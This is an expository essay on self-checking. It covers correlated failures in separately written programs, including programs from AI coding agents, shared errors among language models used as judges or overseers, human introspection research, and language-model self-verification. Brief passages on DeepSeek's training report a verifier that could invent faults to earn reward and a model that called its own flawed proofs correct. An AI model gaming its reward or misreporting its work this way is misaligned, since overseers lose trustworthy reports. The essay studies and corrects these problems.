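### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

If a reasoner repeats its own errors, the obvious remedy is to use a different one. Engineers tried this with software in the 1970s and 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them give. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. The predictions of very high reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

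Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the students did not discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

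The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

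Programs from both universities shared faults. One was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, since the points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They add that testing may catch the unusual mistakes first, leaving the common ones.

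Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that nobody had tested this. They added that a NASA group had since found dependent failures in 20 programs developed by a method close to the one their critics recommended. Knight and Leveson's experiment has clear limits because it covered one fairly small task and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

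Voting among programs written by separate programmers still removed most of the failures. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a vote among three would have failed on about one, given the failure rates that Knight and Leveson list.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Using five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. The most common mistake again came from geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many computed the circle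 that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs in all three languages made this mistake.

Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting a few bad programs, the worst of which failed 10,469 times by itself. No group of three failed more than 419 times. Within each language taken alone, there were also 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed together, so there seems to have been a fixed set of hard cases that changing the language did not remove.

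*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares using one model several times with using several models, based on programs by twelve models for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. A different model therefore gave a better second opinion than the same model did, but its failures were still far from independent.

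### Shared errors across language models

Programs are convenient for studying this because a computer can run them a million times, but the same pattern appears when models answer ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another set of 12,032. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer. In the first set, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

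Random picking is a low baseline for how often wrong answers match, because a good examiner writes wrong options that look right, and two people who have never met will often choose the same one. But agreement is worth about the same whether the models share training data or are just misled by the same wrong options. Suppose a second model gives the same answer 80% of the time when the first is right, and is itself wrong half the time when the first is wrong. If its wrong answers match the first model's 60% of the time, it will agree with 30% of the first model's errors, and the likelihood ratio of its agreement is 2.7. If they matched only a third of the time, the ratio would be 4.8.

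Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for both of those factors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just by both being right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike good models are. Their measure corrects for this:

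similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are, using the probability each model gives to every option. The measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause is still unclear.

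Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses when the right choice was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula for effective votes, their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

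When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

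Voting does better in other comparisons. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models from different families chose among answers that one model had written. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the answers, the panel beat that model's own majority vote by 20 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 6.6 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. But one model voting by itself is easier to beat than the best model available. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that get a problem wrong can give many different wrong answers, far more than on a legal question with a few printed options.

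Hossain and colleagues also found that a weaker judge can be more independent. The errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of five much smaller models, which were right about two thirds of the time. Adding the five to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of its majority from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone scored 93.3%, although they were worth only 1.4 effective votes. Their errors were less independent than the larger panel's, but they made so many fewer that their majority was still more accurate.

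## How well people check their own reasoning

The usefulness of a person's self-check depends on how often that person approves their own mistakes. Psychologists usually measure this by giving participants problems whose answers only the researchers know. Much of the early work used small groups of students, and later researchers have disputed some of the best-known results.

### Testing one's own hypothesis

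In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them these fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. The students kept a written record, so they didn't have to remember earlier answers. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident of it.

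The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students thought of a narrower rule, typically numbers that go up in twos, and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24. The answer was yes each time, because numbers that go up in twos are also in increasing order. A yes was certain whether the student's rule was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio was 1. Even so, the students who got the rule wrong felt sure enough to announce it after fewer than four sets on average.

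Only six of the 29 found the rule on their first attempt. They had tried eight sets of numbers on average, and far more of their sets broke a rule they had been considering than the other participants' sets did. One of the six began with even numbers at equal intervals, then tried 2, 6, 8 and later 1, 17, 23, and found the rule in nine minutes.

Of the 22 people who announced a wrong rule, ten gave the right one next, after hearing they were wrong. Nine others announced at least one more wrong rule, and a few of these rules were the rejected one in new words. One 19-year-old woman announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. Told this was wrong, she tried 6, 10, 14, then 7, 11, 15 and 2, 25, 48, and got a yes each time. She then announced that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule for rising numbers. Before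 giving up after 45 minutes, she also tried 12, 9, 8 and 77, 75, 71. These do break her rule, but they also run downwards, so the answer was no and she learned little from it.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, accept that people mostly test cases they expect to fit, which many later experiments have also found, but they deny that this amounts to avoiding evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis predicts a yes and the answer is no, the person learns that it is wrong. Had the rule been "three even numbers", a student who tried 1, 3, 5 as an example of going up in twos would have discovered the mistake at once. The method fails completely only when the hypothesis is too narrow and every case that fits it also fits the true rule, and Wason deliberately designed his task that way.

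In many situations, testing the expected cases is the better method. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 have a disease, and a doctor has a theory about who they are that also picks out 1,000 people, 600 of them correctly. The theory is then wrong about 400 of the people it picks, and it misses 400 sick people among the other 99,000. If the doctor examines people the theory picks, she finds an error 40% of the time. If she examines people it clears, she finds one 0.4% of the time. More generally, when a theory picks out about as many cases as there really are,

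P(error in a case it picks) / P(error in a case it clears) = (1 − p) / p

where p is the share of all cases that have the property. The ratio is above 1 for anything rarer than one in two, and Klayman and Ha argue that most things people want to explain are that rare.

This defends the students' habit better than their confidence, because they would have got a run of yeses whether or not their rule was too narrow. Ryan Tweney and colleagues found in 1980 that a small change in wording helped a great deal. Instead of answering yes or no, they called every increasing set DAX and every other set MED. Participants now thought they had two rules to discover and looked for examples of both. When they tried a set as an example of MED, they expected it not to be DAX, so they made the tests the earlier students had neglected without having to think of them as attempts to prove themselves wrong.

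### Knowing one's own reasons

People often recheck a judgement by reviewing their reasons for it, which only helps if those were the actual reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't tell whether they were. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by to pick the best pair and say why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everybody denied that it had mattered.

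People also report influences that had no effect. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect when they saw it afterwards. The researchers concluded that people explain their reactions with a general theory of what moves readers, which an outsider could apply just as well, and mistake the result for something they have observed in themselves.

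Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general. They admit that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately describe how she compared the stockings without knowing what made her favour the ones on the right. But to check her judgement, she would need to know about the cause she hasn't noticed.

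The best evidence that people know their own reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, who ran five studies with 1,144 people. In two of them, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.80 on average in one study and 0.86 in the other, and at 0.57 in a third study about films. Decision scientists had predicted lower accuracy. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices described that participant's reasons less accurately than the participant did, so participants were probably not just inferring their reasons from their choices.

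Participants in these studies could see every possible influence on the screen and knew they were weighing them, whereas few people would consider whether stockings are on the left or the right a reason to buy them. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence correctly when it was noticeable and a plausible cause. Someone reviewing their reasons alone can check the considerations they had in mind, but may never think of the one that determined their choice.

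Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. Some participants praised a feature that only the rejected face had, so it could not have been the reason for their choice. Independent raters found the explanations given after a swap just as confident and detailed as those for choices participants had actually made.

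Psychologists, including some of the same team, have since found this effect, known as choice blindness, with sounds, tastes and smells, but they disagree about what it shows. Participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite or puzzled to mention it. According to a report on the website of The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) concludes the opposite from two experiments with 64 people in all, which measured pupil size as a sign of surprise. Participants' pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they reported the swap, and they often identified swaps afterwards that they hadn't mentioned at the time. These results are good evidence that the original figures overstate the blindness, but weaker evidence that people consciously noticed every swap, because pupils may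 widen without the person being aware of the change, and only 11 people in the first experiment had any swaps that they failed to report even afterwards.

On either reading, people easily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. So a person's ability to give reasons for a conclusion is poor evidence that they reached it for those reasons.

### Writing it out, and meeting it as a stranger's

People working alone can notice some gaps in their own understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked 16 graduate students at Yale to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, although nobody had yet shown them a correct explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called the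 initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth and found it again in larger groups.

The illusion was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, and people showed little or none of it for the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits. A person who can't remember a capital usually realises this straight away. With a lock, she can picture the parts and knows what happens when the key turns, and she can easily mistake this for knowing how the parts make it happen. She notices the difference when she tries to write the explanation and reaches a step she can't explain.

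People using this method can find gaps in their understanding but easily overlook false beliefs. Someone with a complete but mistaken theory of flush toilets will write a full explanation without difficulty and may end up more confident than before. Noticing a gap also doesn't always lead people to reconsider their views. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to replicate earlier findings that explaining how a political policy would work makes people's views of it less extreme. In three preregistered attempts, participants reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

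People may scrutinize an argument less because it is their own, even when it is fully written out. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) showed this in *The selective laziness of reasoning* by adapting the choice blindness trick. Participants solved a series of short reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then saw the answers and arguments of people who had disagreed with them, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as the other person's, and displayed a different answer as the participant's. About half of the participants noticed the swap. Among those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier.

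People who took their own argument for someone else's were more likely to reject it if it was wrong than if it was right, so they weren't just hostile to other people's opinions. They had been able to see what was wrong with the argument but had not looked hard enough while they thought of it as their own. This is a hopeful result for self-checking, because it means that people are able to find many of the errors they miss when they reread their own reasoning. However, the people who did not notice the trick may have been those who had thought least about the problem, and so were least attached to their answers.

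### Whether intelligence protects

Intelligence does not seem to stop people from thinking they are less biased than others. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, reported two studies of this belief, the first with 482 undergraduates. They described well-known biases, such as the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it, and asked the students how prone they and the average student were to each one. The students generally thought that others were more prone than they were. This belief, called the bias blind spot, was no weaker among those who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, and if anything was slightly stronger.

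West and colleagues also gave the students problems that tend to bring out the biases. Students who claimed no special immunity did no better on these problems than the others, though a clever student might be right to think herself less biased than average. The researchers measured what the students believed about themselves in general and didn't ask them to check a particular piece of reasoning, so the study can't show that intelligent people are bad at finding their own errors. It does suggest that being intelligent doesn't help people recognize when they need to check for them.

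Emily Pronin, who helped name the blind spot, argues that it arises because people judge other people's bias by what those people do, but look for their own by searching their thoughts. If the shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings had searched their thoughts, they would have found nothing about position and concluded that they were unbiased.

### Solitary checks that work

Telling people to be fair has the same weakness, because it leaves them to look for a bias they can't see. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found that when supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, each side thought the study that agreed with them was better done. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two remedies. The researchers asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether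 they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The request to be unbiased did little, while considering the opposite largely removed the bias.

A second experiment in the same paper found a similar advantage when people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality, a task much like the number task. The instruction works by giving people a definite comparison. A supporter of the death penalty who dismisses a study because it covers only a few states can ask whether she would have minded that if the study had supported her view. She can answer without new information, and her answer may reveal a double standard. But imagining different results won't reveal a flaw in both studies that she doesn't know about.

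The gain from a second attempt is easier to measure when people estimate quantities. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the crowd within*, asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. When the second guess was immediate, averaging helped about a tenth as much as averaging with another person's guess. After three weeks it helped about a third as much, perhaps because people had forgotten their first answer. Steegen and colleagues (2014) replicated the basic gain in a preregistered study.

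These fractions show roughly how closely a person's errors repeat. Averaging two equally good guesses cuts the expected squared error by (1 − ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors of two different people correlate at 0.4, averaging their guesses removes 30% of the squared error. Averaging one person's two immediate guesses would then remove a tenth as much, or 3%, so the errors in those guesses would correlate at 0.94. With three weeks between the guesses, averaging would remove a third as much, or 10%, and the correlation would be 0.8.

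Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The wisdom of many in one mind*, tried to get a more independent second guess without the wait. They asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events. Before guessing again, some students had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and work out whether it was more likely too early or too late. Averaging their two guesses reduced the error by about 4%, compared with almost nothing for students who simply guessed again. Averaging with another student's guess reduced it by about 7%. White and Antonakis later questioned how these gains were measured, and Herzog and Hertwig published a defence, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

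Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments*, analysed 1.2 million entries to guessing competitions in which people could win prizes and enter repeatedly. Averaging a person's own guesses improved accuracy, especially when time had passed between the guesses. But the average of many guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people.

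### Which errors people catch alone

People can catch an error on their own when they change their procedure in a way that reveals it. Writing out how a lock works exposes a missing step in their understanding, and imagining the opposite result exposes a double standard in how they judge evidence. Averaging a first guess with another made a few weeks later cancels some of the random error in an estimate. Good intentions and general intelligence help much less, because neither gives a person a different procedure to follow.

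The errors that remain are the ones shared by every procedure the person thinks of trying. They include influences she would never suspect, false beliefs that leave no gap in the explanation, and systematic errors in her estimates. She may be able to correct such an error but not do so, because nothing prompts her to look in the right place. The students with the number puzzle could have tried 1, 17, 23 at any point, but most didn't think of anything like it until someone told them they were wrong.

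## How well language models check their own answers

Researchers can measure self-checking more easily in a language model than in a person. They can give a model thousands of questions with known answers, ask it to review what it wrote, and count how many answers get better and how many get worse. The first careful measurements, on models from 2023, were discouraging. Developers have since trained models to find their own errors, and some of these models now do this well in mathematics.

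### The first measurements

Huang and colleagues tested four models on questions that earlier researchers had used to argue that self-correction works. These included school maths problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA. Each model answered a question, then twice reviewed its answer for problems and answered again with the review in its prompt.

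| Model and questions | First answer right | Right after two reviews | Right when reviews stop at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows results from the method used in the earlier studies. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer, none of the four improved on either set with any wording the researchers tried. GPT-3.5 lost almost half of its correct answers about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think a request to review the answer pushed the model towards one of them.

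How much harm a review did depended on the model and the wording of the request. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its maths score fell from 91.5% to 91.0% after two rounds, a difference of one question out of 200. The same request lowered the maths score of Llama-2, a weaker model, from 62.0% to 41.5%.

The gains in the last column are also about what random guessing would produce. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a model told that its answer is wrong has four left. A program that picked a new option at random each time would correct half of the missed questions within two tries. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, it would reach about 88%, slightly below GPT-3.5's own result. Starting from GPT-4's, it would reach 91%, which is higher than GPT-4's own result.

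Other reported gains came from an incomplete first prompt. In one task, a model had to write a text that included a list of given words, and repeated self-review had raised its score from 44 to 67. But the review prompts explained the task more fully than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-review then lowered the score to 75.1. They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to the maths problems. This scored 83.0% with nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

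### GPT-4 against a sound verifier

A model can fail at self-correction because it misjudges its answers or because it can't produce better ones. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) separated these causes in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* by sometimes replacing the model's own judgement with a sound verifier, a program that applies the rules of the task and so never passes a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

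Researchers gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds. The Game of 24 involves combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring involves colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld problems ask for a series of moves that rearranges some blocks. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same kind of problem but renames the moves and conditions so that familiar words give no help.

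| Task | First answer right | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier checks | Same question asked afresh, sound verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to solve each problem and check its own answer, and this checking lowered its score on three of the four tasks. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. On these two tasks, it therefore kept discarding correct answers and trying again until it ran out of rounds.

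In the Game of 24, GPT-4 was a fairly good checker. It approved 79% of correct expressions and 10% of wrong ones, so its approval had a likelihood ratio of about 7.6, far higher than the coding agents' 2.5 or so. But GPT-4 solved only 5% of these problems at the first attempt. Out of 100 first answers, it would be expected to approve four of the five right ones and ten of the 95 wrong ones, so most of the answers it approved would be wrong. In Blocksworld, the ratio was lower, about 4.6, but GPT-4 got 40% of the problems right at the first attempt, so about three quarters of the answers it approved would be right. Blocksworld is the one task on which checking its own answers helped GPT-4.

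GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans in the ordinary version of Blocksworld, a smaller share than in the other version, although both have the same logic. Its checking in the ordinary version seems to have depended on familiar words as well as on following the rules.

In the last column, GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times without seeing its earlier attempts, stopping when the verifier found a correct answer. This worked about as well as telling GPT-4 that its last attempt was wrong, so most of the improvement came from having many guesses and a reliable way to pick out a good one. Blocksworld was again an exception, with GPT-4's score rising to 87% when the verifier also named the first mistake in each plan.

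Many answers, such as the factors of 8051, are easier to check than to find, but Stechly and colleagues doubted that this helps language models. They suspected that a model both solves and checks by something closer to recalling similar text, so checking might be no easier for it than solving. Cai and colleagues caution that results like these concern particular models, prompts and tasks, and don't establish that language models can't correct themselves. Neither experiment involved a model trained to check its own work.

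### Training a model to find errors

Most mathematics training rewards a model for reaching the right answer. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded three small models only for judging their own answers correctly.

1. The model writes eight solutions to a maths problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known answer and labels the solution right or wrong.
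3. The program discards problems on which all eight solutions are wrong, and selects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the rest.
4. The model reads a problem with one of these solutions and judges whether the solution is right.
5. If its judgement matches the label, it earns a reward, and the training adjusts its weights to make such judgements more likely.

The third step matters because a model can otherwise score well without learning to check solutions. If nine in ten solutions were right, it could get nine tenths of the rewards by approving all of them.

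Chen and colleagues then asked the models to judge another model's solutions. Training on checking raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46% to 62% and the largest model's from 64% to 70%. Training only on solving problems left the smallest model's accuracy at 46%, which fits their claim that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to check. But it raised the largest model's to 69%, almost as high as training on checking did.

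The models trained only to judge also became good at solving. Over six sets of maths problems, the largest one got 38.4% right on average, compared with 38.9% when trained to solve instead, and it wrote about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to notice mistakes while working. To test this, they used another model to insert errors into partly written solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained to judge reached the correct answer more often than the others. This bears on the question, raised by Huang and colleagues, of why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one to begin with. A model that learns to check may catch more errors before it answers.

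This method needs a final answer that a program can check, and a proof doesn't have one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with this. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs written by a model, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then trained a language model as a verifier, which had to list the faults in a proof and score it. The verifier received more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

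This reward had a loophole, because a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the faults it listed. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's lists, and DeepSeek trained a second checker on those grades to judge whether the faults were real. With this checker's scores included in the reward, the average quality of the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The same checker produced those figures, though, so the verifier may partly have learned to write lists that this checker scores highly.

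DeepSeek next trained a model to write proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed this by rewarding honest self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment

The verifier supplies the proof score and judges the self-assessment. The accuracy term is 1 when the model gives its proof the same score as the verifier does, and falls towards 0 as the two scores move apart. A worthless proof gets a reward of 0 if the model gives it full marks, but 0.24 if the model scores it as a failure and accurately explains why. A correct proof that the model also scores as correct gets a reward of 1. The reward is therefore highest when the model repairs any faults before it finishes, and next highest when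 it reports the faults it can't repair.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used this one model to write, check and revise proofs. The model wrote 64 proofs of a problem and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, and repeated the process for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. On the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

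### An olympiad without tools

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without further training. (Yichen Huang was not involved in the 2023 study.) They gave each model the same olympiad problems, with web search, code and all other tools switched off. Their procedure has six steps.

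1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour above reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves that solution.
3. The same model, now told to act as a strict grader and not to fix anything, goes through the solution line by line. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps in the justification.
4. It may go over this list and delete complaints that are mistaken.
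5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. It accepts a solution that passes the grading five times, and gives up on one that keeps having serious faults.

Huang and Yang report correct solutions to five of the six problems with each of the three models. MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, had earlier let the same models write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best. Human graders gave the chosen solutions 21% to 38% of the marks.

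In the first experiments, Gemini received hints for two problems, such as a suggestion to try mathematical induction. It later solved both without hints but needed more computing. All three models failed on the sixth problem, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a grid while leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. Gemini's proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in the next.

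### Do these results refute the argument?

These results give defenders of self-checking a strong case. The models received no outside information while they worked on the olympiad, and the same weights wrote and judged each proof. If reasoners mostly repeat their own errors (premise 2 of the argument), the model's approval should have been weak evidence that a proof was correct, and repeated reviews should have left the faults in place. But the reviews turned poor drafts into proofs that experts accepted. These proofs were also in ordinary mathematical prose, which many researchers had thought only a person could grade. Huang and Yang did not modify the models, so the ability must already have been present in ordinary commercial models by 2025, even though a similar request had made GPT-4 perform worse two years earlier.

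Much of this argument succeeds. A model can find its own errors well enough that its approval is substantial evidence, at least for claims that reasoning alone can settle. Premise 2 describes a tendency that varies between reasoners and that training can reduce. The fact that the same model produced the answer is therefore no longer enough reason to dismiss its self-check.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from checking. Huang and Yang point out that Gemini could use only 32,768 thinking tokens in a single response, which is too few for a typical olympiad problem. The second step gave it another 32,768, and the solutions had already improved noticeably before any grading began. Huang and Yang also repeated the whole procedure until they got a correct solution. Some of the gain may therefore have come from working on the problem for longer, which would help even a model that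 could not judge its own work.

Requiring a proof to pass five checks helps only with faults that the grader sometimes catches. If the grader misses a fault at random one time in five, a proof with that fault will pass all five checks only about once in 3,000 attempts. But if it misses the fault every time, five passes are no better evidence than one. Huang and Yang had the impression that their grader seldom missed a critical error, but they didn't measure how often it did. DeepSeek's 64 checks have the same limitation. Shao and colleagues report that when the model had not fully solved a problem, it "typically" found the real faults in its own proof, so it presumably missed some.

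Here too, only people outside the model could establish whether the self-checks work. MathArena provided the most independent test when it ran Huang and Yang's published code on a university competition held after the code came out. Gemini scored 94.5% with the procedure, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd. Huang and Yang also published every olympiad proof in full so that any mathematician can check them. Shao and colleagues relied on experts for the competition results, but used their own verifier to show that proofs improve with each round of self-correction. If the verifier consistently misses some kind of fault, part of that improvement isn't real.

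### Where the skill came from

Chen and colleagues trained their models to check answers by comparing the models' judgements with known answers thousands of times. DeepSeek trained its verifier on mathematicians' scores. Google, xAI and OpenAI haven't published the details of how they trained the models that Huang and Yang used, but Chen and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to training in which a program compares a model's answers with correct ones.

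So the models did have outside checks, but during training rather than during the competition. Suppose Roxanne compares her fuel gauge with a dipstick every morning for a month and adjusts the gauge whenever it is wrong. After that she can reasonably rely on the gauge alone, because her earlier checks make each new reading good evidence.

Learning to check from others doesn't make a self-check worse. A mathematician who rereads her proof learned what a gap looks like from teachers who marked her work, and her second reading is still worth doing. But the source of the skill does affect where it can be trusted. If Roxanne only ever compared the gauge with the dipstick when the tank was more than half full, she has little reason to trust the gauge when the tank is nearly empty.

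DeepSeek went furthest in replacing outside labels. As the proofs became harder to mark, Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used further checks to confirm any faults it reported. A proof was labelled with the lowest score any report gave it if enough of the reports giving that score held up, and with full marks if no reported fault held up. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced the mathematicians entirely.

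To some extent, a model can improve by its own judgement alone, because confirming a fault that has already been pointed out is easier than finding one. The model can search a proof for faults many times and then check the faults it reports, which produces labels that are more accurate than a single judgement. But the process started from experts' scores, and the researchers checked that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. It also works only for faults that the verifier finds at least occasionally. If the verifier never notices a certain kind of fault, a proof with only that kind of fault gets full marks, and the next verifier learns to approve the same fault.

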